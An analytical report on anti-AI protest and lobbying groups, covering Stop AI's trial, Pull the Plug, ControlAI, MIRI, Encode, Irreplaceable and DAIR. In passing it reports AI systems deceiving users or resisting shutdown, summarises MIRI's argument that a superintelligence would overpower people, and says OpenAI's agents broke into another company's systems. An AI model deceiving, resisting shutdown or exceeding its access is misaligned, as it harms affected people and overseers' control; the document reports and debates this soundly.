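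Friends said that he had been under great stress and feared that AI would hurt his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. One man's crisis is poor evidence about a whole movement, but it does show a gap in the argument from necessity. If the danger is as close and as large as Kaufmyn says, it is hard to see how that argument alone could justify chaining a door but not violence, so the commitment to non-violence needs another basis.

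Stop AI's remaining leaders seem to have recognised this. They ended 2025 with a vigil at City Hall, where they prayed for the protection of every human life, including those of AI companies' staff. Members of Extinction Rebellion, the British-born climate movement, have been mentoring the leaders, who now talk about surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as extinction. Five people lead the group.

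### The blockade goes to court

The case that came to trial arose from a protest on 22 February 2025, when protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Someone at the company called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain and cited them, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. Prosecutors charged Kaufmyn, Reichstadter and Kirchner with misdemeanours.

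The defence wanted Altman as a witness. An investigator from the public defender's office tried several times to serve him with a subpoena, an order to testify, at OpenAI's headquarters and through its website, a spokesperson said in Futurism's *Legal Trouble*. In November 2025 the investigator walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served Altman during his appearance with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national news. The court quashed the subpoena in December, though Kaufmyn still hoped to have it reissued when her trial began.

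Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to rely on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime if the defendant committed it to prevent a more serious harm. California's standard jury instructions put the burden on the defendant, who has to show that all of the following are more likely than not:

- she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or somebody else
- she had no adequate legal alternative
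- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided
- she actually believed that the act was necessary
- a reasonable person would have believed so too
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself

Few people would doubt Kaufmyn's sincerity, and a padlock on a closed office endangers hardly anyone. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* reports that Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who also spoke at PauseAI's Brussels conference, testified about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe. His testimony could help persuade jurors that her fear was reasonable. It does much less to show that the harm was an emergency that Saturday, or that a chain would prevent it. The police had also offered her the legal alternative of standing on the pavement a few feet away, though she would presumably reply that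 doing so had achieved nothing.

Protesters have often tried the necessity defence, and many never get it before a jury. Five climate activists who had blocked an oil train in Washington state called witnesses who included a climate scientist, a doctor and a railway whistleblower. After three days of testimony, the judge refused to let the jury consider necessity, according to The Stranger's *Delta 5 Trial Update* (2016). The best-known success was in London. Common Dreams' *'Huge Moment for Justice'* (2019) reports that a jury there cleared Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, and another man of all charges after they argued necessity. However, English and American law differ, and an acquittal does not bind other juries.

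A California appeal court also rejected the necessity defense in an animal-rights trespass case, but it allowed a narrower argument. If a crime requires a specific intent, such as trespassing in order to interfere with a business, a defendant may argue that she honestly but wrongly believed necessity made her conduct legal. The defendant in that case could cite opinions he had obtained from a law professor and a former prosecutor, according to Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*. One of Kaufmyn's charges also required a specific intent, so future blockaders may well consult a lawyer beforehand.

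### The verdict and the sentence

The jury found Kaufmyn guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. Krueger said afterwards that the jury had rejected her necessity defence, which suggests that Judge Michael Begert had allowed them to consider it. Begert then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of what Mishaan called First Amendment (free speech) issues.

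In June 2026 Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in custody counts as two. She must also stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters and either pay fines and fees or do 128 hours of community service, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. Kaufmyn had faced up to a year in jail and expected about 30 days. She began her sentence on 14 August, aged 69.

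She was the first person sentenced to jail for an anti-AI protest, though IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for one. Reichstadter had been held without bond in the county jail the previous December for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises against a judge's order.

Krueger thought Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", NDTV reported. The comparison is too generous. Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting against, so her arrest called the rule itself into question. Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law, so a court could convict her without deciding anything about AI. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, presented the verdict as a defence of public safety.

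The trial at first brought the warning little publicity. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that responded to the press release for the opening day. CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* relied largely on the prosecutors' account of the chain and the padlock. The story spread widely only when Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, went to jail, and this time reporters quoted her and Russell on the dangers of AI. Her jailing drew more coverage than a professor's testimony had.

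Of the other two defendants, Kirchner was still missing when Kaufmyn's trial opened, and Reichstadter was awaiting trial in February 2026. By early December, no news outlet appears to have reported that Reichstadter's trial had taken place.

Kaufmyn said the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", but she did not plan to stop organising. Even before the judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI, she and her colleagues had begun shifting their attention from company executives to San Francisco's City Hall. "Really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies," she told Gazetteer SF. She hopes to win over the city's supervisors, starting with their president, Rafael Mandelman, an old acquaintance.

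This is ordinary local lobbying, far short of a worldwide ban, which no city can impose. It also fits poorly with her defence in court, since someone who thinks it worth asking elected officials for help will find it harder to convince a jury that she had no legal alternative.

### Students in OpenAI's lobby

On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, students occupied OpenAI's new lobbying office in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. They had just attended a training session run by the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, with QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. More than 30 gathered there and unfurled a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future". Police arrested 13 people after the group had occupied the front lobby for two hours, according to Sunrise's account in Common Dreams. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*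 (Wilkins, 2026) also reports 13 arrests.

An earlier Sunrise protest outside Altman's house was mainly about his support for President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", with AI's energy use and lost jobs as minor themes, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In Washington, the students talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections. One sign said "OpenAI Bought My Senator", and Sunrise's executive director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, accused technology billionaires of spending millions on "legalized bribes" to stop regulation.

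Their reason for breaking the law therefore differs from Stop AI's. Kaufmyn thinks there is too little time for ordinary politics, while the students think writing to a senator is useless however much time there is, because companies have bought the politicians. They don't need to believe any forecast about extinction or superintelligence, which probably makes it easier to recruit on a campus. They chose a lobbying office because a disruption there draws attention to the influence they object to, and they don't claim that sitting in a lobby will prevent the harm. The wider campaign asks politicians in more than 20 states to "Dump Big Tech".

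### Pull the Plug

Pull the Plug has a similar complaint about corporate power, but it wants to change who makes the decisions. According to Transformer, Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025 with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Hallam announced its online launch, and Reichstadter shared the announcement. By October 2026 it had about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40. Some had come from Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, another climate group that blocked roads.

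Pull The Plug's organisers concentrate on present harms. Their *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train language models, and the environmental harm from data centres, and says that women, racialised people and trans people suffer most. Lurken told Transformer that catastrophe was less likely, though very serious.

Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies could backfire. Stop AI's members have already decided what they want, but an assembly might hear the evidence and allow most of what Pull the Plug's marchers dislike. The group would then have to accept the result or give up its main principle. Climate campaigners have made the same demand for years, and Transformer points out that such proposals have rarely made much progress. A government would have to promise to obey an assembly before knowing its recommendations,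 and Members of Parliament may reasonably object that voters elected them to make these decisions.

Pull the Plug says in *Let People Control AI* that it will set up an assembly itself if ministers refuse. That would avoid the wait, but nobody would have to follow the assembly's recommendations.

Its members also interrupt industry events. In September 2026, one of them stood on a chair at a London AI conference with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were at best completely incompetent. A clip of the protest received 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. A few weeks later, four members planned to disrupt a dinner at a London hotel where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. One filmed while two others unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" until people wrestled them out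 of the door, according to the Guardian report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

An interruption like this takes seconds and stops no research. The footage matters more, since the activists edit it and put it online for people who weren't there. The young bartender who filmed the Nvidia protest said she wanted to show others they did not have to feel powerless. By that measure, the tactic has worked with little effort. News of the Nvidia dinner even reached readers in Croatia, but without the group's message. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reported that Pull the Plug wants to ban AI, while the group says the opposite on its website.

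### The march of 5 December 2026

Pull the Plug returned to lawful marching for its largest event of the autumn, on 5 December. Demonstrators walked from the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to Mills. More than 30 organisations took part, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK, Women in Safe AI and Extinction Rebellion, as listed in LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). The sign-up form offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs.

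The marchers called for tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres, a much more local demand than PauseAI's call for a treaty. A bookkeeper named Jacqueline told ETV Bharat that AI was already taking people's jobs and using up farmland and water while a few people at the top got rich. Another marcher, Gigi El-Halaby, called it "representative of corporate power". Some placards, such as "Stop AI before it stops us", would also have suited PauseAI's rally two weeks earlier.

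The organisers called the march one of the largest anti-AI demonstrations so far. LaPresse and Mills both put the crowd in the hundreds, so it was probably no bigger than PauseAI's, which drew around 1,000 by the higher estimates. Many of the more than 30 organisations in the alliance campaign mainly on other subjects and may have lent their names without bringing many members. That might explain why the march apparently drew no more people than one group with a single demand.

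After the march, Pull the Plug invited people to a meeting to discuss the results of what it calls Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Anyone could attend, so the meeting lacked the random selection that is supposed to make an assembly representative. People who had just marched against AI were unlikely to reflect the views of the wider public.

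## Organisations that campaign through expert statements and lobbying

Other groups that want to stop superintelligence rarely march. They collect signatures from people whom politicians already respect, and they ask legislators for meetings.

Like PauseAI's leaders, these organisations believe that some politicians privately worry about AI but keep quiet because few of their voters mention it. They think these politicians also fear looking foolish or hostile to business. Speaking out is less risky for them if Nobel laureates have already done so, if colleagues in other parties agree, and if constituents write to them about it. An adviser to ControlAI, a campaign group in London, recalls in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026) that when the group first showed a statement about AI to some MPs and their staff, they replied that nobody would sign anything containing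 the word "extinction". More than 100 legislators have since signed the statement.

### From a warning to a demand

In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it at its launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, and the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, left out remedies because he thought listing them would dilute the message.

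That omission also made it easy for the company heads to sign. They agreed that AI might kill everyone and kept building it without breaking any promise. The sentence committed them to very little, but it has been useful as cover for politicians. ControlAI repeats it in the first line of its own statement, so an MP who signs only has to agree that Nobel laureates and company heads have warned of extinction, without vouching for the risk herself.

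The Future of Life Institute went further on 22 October 2025, demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported doing so. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, among the first to sign. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, added five Nobel laureates, a former president of Ireland and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bannon and Rice agree on little else, which makes it harder for either American party to dismiss the demand as the other side's idea.

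The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* said the statement had the broadest group of signatories of any open letter on AI safety. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures at the time, and the Future of Life Institute's latest published count is 134,015.

The signatories set two conditions for lifting the ban, but did not say who would judge whether scientists agree or how large a public majority would be enough. Also, nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) defended the short text against this criticism, reading it as a principle that nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence, at least under present conditions. He added that the loudest critics think superintelligence is many years away, so by their own forecasts a sensible ban would hardly affect AI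 development for now.

That is a good answer to those critics, but not to a company that expects to build superintelligence soon. Its lawyers would need to know which training runs were illegal. Someone would have to define the limit, and some signatories would probably object to it.

Opponents can collect signatures too. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, circulated a letter whose signatories expected AI to become a "trusted co-pilot" in work, health care and education (Fortune, 2023). An official who would rather do nothing can therefore cite experts. A signature probably counts for more when it comes from someone with something to lose. For instance, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed the employees' petition of July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).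 These people know the systems well and depend on the companies for their pay.

### ControlAI's meetings with legislators

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, wants governments to ban superintelligence worldwide through treaties modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons. ControlAI (2026) argues that no country will accept the sacrifices such a policy requires until its politicians understand the danger, and that most have never heard of it. Its staff therefore write to every legislator they can to request a meeting, where they explain the risk in person and ask for a public signature.

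The adviser who wrote about the briefings had given more than 140. She says MPs have small teams, often two to five people, and no time to search for technical papers. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users or resist being shut down without being programmed to. A politician's party mattered less than whether they had a background in computing or a child who worked in technology. One MP stopped her halfway through a briefing to ask what he was supposed to do, saying he could go home "very aware" and still not know. She now suggests practical steps early in the conversation.

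ControlAI's first request to British legislators is mild. Those who sign its *Campaign Statement* agree that specialised AI is good for growth and public services, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should introduce the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. The statement does not mention a ban, which ControlAI raises later, once a legislator knows the subject. ControlAI is more direct in Canada, where legislators who sign the Canadian *Campaign Statement* ask their government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

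*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 British legislators had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings. Of the legislators they met who did not already support the campaign, 48.5% signed afterwards. That rate is impressive for a subject most of them had barely considered, but it excludes everyone who ignored the invitation, and people who agree to a meeting about extinction are presumably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

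Emails from voters produced far fewer signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, to which lgonza attributes five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. This result may be relevant to PauseAI, which also gives supporters a tool for sending messages quickly. The emails may still have made some legislators more willing to accept a meeting, but nobody has measured this effect.

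ControlAI measures its success mostly by what its staff have done and whom they have reached. For 2025 it lists more than 110 supporters in the British legislatures, two debates in the House of Lords, 18 media articles, 14 videos with online creators and over 160,000 messages from constituents to British and American politicians. It also says its work led to a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These figures show that more politicians have heard the argument, but not that any government has changed its policy. ControlAI acknowledges this by describing 2026 as the year to turn momentum in Britain into "concrete policy change".

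### How fast is fast?

lgonza and the co-author call ControlAI's campaign one of the fastest in recent British politics. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose both facts. They compared the campaign with eight others, and their headline figure for ControlAI includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The table below uses their numbers for four of the campaigns but counts only MPs.

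| Campaign | Aim | MPs who signed | Time | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding AI regulation | about 46 | 16 months | 2.9 | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and nature law | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 | 3–5 |
| The Big Ask | Climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 | 10–20 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour and much more slowly than the People's Pledge. Counting from September 2024, when the adviser says the briefings began, ControlAI's rate falls to 2.3 MPs a month. MPs matter most here because peers never face voters, so a peer risks less by signing and carries less weight in a vote.

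The authors reasonably reply that every other campaign started with a familiar issue. Polls already showed 61% support for an EU referendum when the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and campaigned on a danger that hardly any politician had discussed. At the time, only one sitting legislator in the world, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

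MPs' signatures may be more likely to lead to a law when a large public campaign accompanies them. Friends of the Earth, the environmental charity behind the Big Ask, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and brought more than 100 organisations into a coalition. Signing its motion committed an MP to little, but with this public campaign alongside it, Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has gained its signatories largely without mass public support, which saves money but means that an MP who changes her mind would disappoint few voters.

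Most of its signatories also have little power to decide policy. Backbenchers can embarrass ministers and propose laws, but ministers control most of Parliament's time. Over about a year, British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with technology companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count from official disclosures. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one.

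### What the signatories did next

Several signatories have also taken up the issue in Parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency. In September he introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. ControlAI wrote the bill's text, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lord Hunt opened a Lords debate in January on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support in his first few sentences (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2026).

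More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names five of them besides Sobel, and four of the five had already signed ControlAI's milder statement. This is the best evidence for ControlAI's method, since these four moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. But 93 people at Westminster had signed the milder statement by May, so some of them did not go on to ask for a ban, though perhaps nobody asked them to.

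Burnham's government refused to support the bill. Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law without government support, so most signatories may never have to choose between following their party and backing what they signed. The Lords debate in January was of a kind that ends without a vote. Replying for the government, Liz Lloyd said that Britain would be safer if it led the world in developing and using AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*).

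The signatories also want different things. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that success for her would mean "serious and significant investment" in British AI, along with guardrails and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat. ControlAI does not object to investment in ordinary AI. But a government could fund a national AI industry, call superintelligence a threat in a strategy document and do much of what Berger wants without prohibiting anything.

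ControlAI's answer is that a broad text brings people in and later conversations move them towards more specific positions. Its adviser compares a policy to a building in which a campaigner must protect the supporting walls but can give way over a windowsill. ControlAI considers the ban a supporting wall, yet left it out of its first statement. Sobel's progress suggests that starting broad and becoming specific later can work. The risk is that politicians who never get past the first conversation still count as supporters.

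### A book and a draft treaty

MIRI, whose draft treaty is stricter than PauseAI's, began with the harshest version of the argument. In September 2025 its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had spent most of two decades on technical research into controlling advanced AI, but its leaders concluded that the research would not be ready in time and turned to persuading the public and governments.

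Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers adjust billions of numbers until a modern AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what its goals are. Their main comparison is with evolution, which shaped people to seek sweet food because sugar gave their ancestors energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. A superintelligence could similarly satisfy the drives its training produced in ways its designers never wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would need energy and materials, and that people would be in its way and would lose the resulting conflict.

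Critics can reply that engineers, unlike evolution, can test a system, find a fault and retrain it thousands of times. The authors answer that all this testing happens while the system is too weak to overpower anyone, and that the first real test, when it is strong enough, may allow no second attempt. This is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the title, because goals that differ slightly from the intended ones need not be lethal, and the book's examples can't show how large the difference would be.

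If any superintelligence would kill everyone, it makes no difference who builds it, so a ban has to cover every country. MIRI's draft treaty, published later in 2025, would put all large groups of AI chips in monitored sites and restrict both training runs and research into more efficient training. The book suggests an even lower limit than the treaty's, making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. No government has proposed restrictions nearly this strict.

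Politicians are unlikely to adopt such a text as it stands, but it helps campaigners explain exactly what a ban would involve. PauseAI refers people to MIRI for these details. MIRI also takes part in ControlAI's lobbying. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, for example, testified at the Canadian hearings.

### Encode's bill-by-bill lobbying

Encode, an American youth-led group, asks politicians for much less and gets them to vote on its proposals. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of algorithms in deciding who stays in jail before trial. Its staff now work mainly on specific bills. In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which means it helps a legislator write the text, finds witnesses, answers companies' objections and follows the bill through each committee. Encode co-sponsored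 Senate Bill 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI safety.

This method makes it hard to hide a disagreement behind broad wording, because every committee member sees the same clauses and each vote is recorded. Sponsors have to drop any provision that would stop the bill from passing, so the result falls far short of a ban. But legislators elsewhere can copy a law passed in one state. According to the California State Senate, New York built on California's law and Illinois added compulsory outside audits. The legislators who wrote those state laws have since joined in a letter urging AI companies to accept an independently verified agreement among themselves. Their colleagues respect them, so their support makes it politically safer for other politicians to back a proposal.

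### Irreplaceable and the October walkout

Irreplaceable wants to supply the crowd that most of these organisations lack. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and win federal legislation, as reported in KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). It has not disclosed its donors. On its website Irreplaceable sets out three demands:

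- a say, meaning that ordinary Americans rather than companies decide how and where AI gets used
- a stake, meaning an economy that works for everyone and not only for AI companies and their executives
- a slowdown, which it defines as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks to people and the planet

The third demand is closer to a ban than its name suggests, since preventing a system is more than slowing it down.

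The group called its first national action, a walkout on Tuesday 20 October, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including National Nurses United (the largest American nurses' union), the consumer group Public Citizen, Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race. Only a few are mainly concerned with extinction, and several campaigned on quite different issues until recently.

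Organisers announced rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED, the only outlet that appears to have published a count. Stop the AI Race had led about 400 marchers in the city in July, but that march was on a Saturday, whereas Irreplaceable asked people to leave work or class. Rallies elsewhere may have been much bigger. Reporters in Colorado and Boston described several without saying how many people came, so it is unclear whether the walkout as a whole succeeded.

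Their reports show that "freeze" meant different things to different people. According to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*, the organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, while a student organiser in nearby Golden talked about cheating, the climate and jobs for programmers. The president of the Massachusetts teachers' union told Boston 25 News that union members wanted "schools, not screens" (*From classrooms to State House*, 2026).

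ControlAI opposes part of this programme. It tells American legislators that it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not address the risk of extinction. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would not reduce that risk either. A senator could therefore respond to Irreplaceable's members by supporting a pause on data centres without doing anything ControlAI asked for.

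Irreplaceable's organisers compare their demand to the nuclear freeze of the early 1980s, when about a million people rallied in New York's Central Park. The journalist Garrison Lovely makes the case at length in *Freeze AI!* (2026). Earlier peace campaigns had lost people in arguments about particular missiles. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, made a proposal anyone could understand, that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Pacifists, retired admirals, trade unions and Catholic bishops could all support it for their own reasons.

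The comparison supports a broad coalition better than a vague demand. Forsberg's freeze proposal was simple but exact, so voters could tell whether a politician supported it. Her supporters also put it on the ballot, starting with three state senate districts in Massachusetts, where 59% voted in favour. Later votes covered about a third of the American electorate and gave politicians firmer evidence of public support than a petition would have.

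Opponents of data centres have already begun to do the same. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, about 45 local measures on data centres were on American ballots in November 2026, and voters passed about 33 that restricted the centres, mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Campaigners against superintelligence have signatures and polls, but no comparable ballot results.

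## DAIR and research led by affected communities

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute rely on the authority of experts, many of whom work for AI companies or used to. Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, thinks researchers' dependence on these companies distorts research on AI. Whoever pays researchers and supplies their computers can decide which questions they ask, and a company has little reason to ask whether its main product does harm. The people who label its data or are judged by its systems usually have no say in the research.

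DAIR offers a place for research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence" and wants affected people to help choose the questions and carry out the research. Its staff and fellows have included Adrienne Williams, who used to deliver parcels for Amazon, and Krystal Kauffman, who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and organises other workers there. DAIR expects people with this experience to notice problems that a computer scientist in California would miss, and to use the findings when they bargain with an employer or lobby a government.

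### Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the industry from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. She became co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she wrote a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine.

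Google approved the paper in October and withdrew its permission in November without written feedback, according to Gebru's former colleagues, whose account appears in The Swaddle's *Open Letters by Tech Industry, Google Employees Criticize Google’s Lack of Transparency*. A manager asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name. She offered to remove her name if Google explained the review and set out a procedure for later ones, and said that otherwise she would leave at a later date. The New Republic's *Who Gets a Say in Our Dystopian Tech Future?* reports that Google quickly accepted what it called her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. She left on 2 December, and by 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition in protest, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported.

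These events support DAIR's case, but they involved more than censorship. Gebru had also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's record on hiring minorities. Her biography on DAIR's website attributes her dismissal to her complaints about discrimination and doesn't mention the paper. The paper still came out, in March 2021, and the row presumably brought it many more readers.

The pressure may have had more effect on the other authors. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits six co-authors, most of whom worked at Google. The published paper names only three besides her, one as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Ali Alkhatib, a researcher at the University of San Francisco, wrote that he could no longer be confident that nobody at Google had removed the radical recommendations from a paper. That is a bigger problem for the field than one dismissal, because readers cannot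 see which sentences a manager has removed.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper five years on

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, which learn to predict words from the words around them, could be too big. They called large models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, these models string words together by probability without understanding them.

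Later events have supported their worries about cost. They cited an estimate that training the basic version of BERT, a Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The larger version of BERT had only 340 million parameters, while the biggest model on their list had 1.6 trillion. They added that running a popular model might eventually cost far more than training it. By November 2026, electricity bills were one of the main reasons American voters restricted data centres.

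"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was also right to doubt that more text makes a model fairer. Young people and people in rich countries produce a disproportionate share of what is on the internet, and the paper argued that racist and misogynistic views are more common online than in the population. It recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document. The leading companies ignored this advice and now disclose little about their training data.

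The claim about understanding has held up worst. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models were "not performing natural language understanding" and succeeded only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating the form of language. They feared that pursuing size would draw resources away from better approaches. Larger models have since learned to write working software and carry out long tasks without supervision, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. If the claim was meant to set a limit on what models could do, they have exceeded it. A defender can define understanding so that no system trained on text has it, but then the claim no longer predicts what such a system can do.

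The explosive growth of large language models also took many other specialists entirely by surprise, Quanta Magazine (2025) reports. Bender stands by the phrase "stochastic parrots". In June 2026 she told IEEE Spectrum that she had meant only language models that generate text, not all AI, and had not intended an insult, according to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”* (2026). That narrows her claim, but the claim is still problematic when applied only to language models.

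"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warned that people see meaning in fluent text even when there is none, which can mislead both the public and experts. Better models do not remove this danger, because a reader who has seen a chatbot give 50 correct answers is less likely to check the next one.

Their boldest recommendation was that researchers back off from ever larger language models. In effect, they wanted to stop the models' growth two years before the pause letter, and for different reasons. A commenter on the Hacker News thread *The LLM warnings Google fired Timnit Gebru over have all come true* asked whether the paper's admirers would still scale models back to the level of GPT-2, a weak OpenAI model from 2019. This exaggerates the proposal, since GPT-3 already existed when the paper came out. But the question is still fair, because anyone who endorses the recommendation today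 should say which benefits of later models they would have given up.

### A separate institute

Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, a year after she left Google. Safiya Noble, who studies racism in search engines, and Ciira wa Maina, an engineer at a Kenyan university, advised her. Code for Science and Society, a non-profit, announced in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S* that it would be DAIR's organisational home. This let Gebru start work without first setting up her own administration.

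DAIR is sceptical about AI but does not reject it. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, DAIR believes that AI is not inevitable, that people can prevent its harms, and that it can be beneficial when diverse groups take part in making it.

### Data workers study their own workplaces

AI companies need people to label images and text, check models' answers and sort violent posts from harmless ones. Outsourcing firms employ many of them, often in poorer countries. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who leads research at DAIR, had interviewed such workers for years. As she explains in *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she won awards and built a career on their stories while their working conditions stayed the same.

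In 2023 she began planning a project in which the workers would do the research. The method goes back to Karl Marx, who published 100 questions in 1880 for French workers to answer about their own jobs. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues describe the modern version in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. The organisers hired each worker for 50 to 70 hours over two or three months at €35 an hour, the pay of a junior academic in Germany. They trained the workers in research methods and gave each an adviser and a budget.

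The workers then chose their own questions, interviewed colleagues and decided how to present the results. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication, because many of the workers had signed confidentiality agreements. Three Facebook and Instagram moderators in Germany recorded a podcast under false names. They disguised their voices and spoke German, since their accents in English might have identified them. Twenty-five workers from ten countries produced 21 works between 2023 and 2025, including comics, films and written reports.

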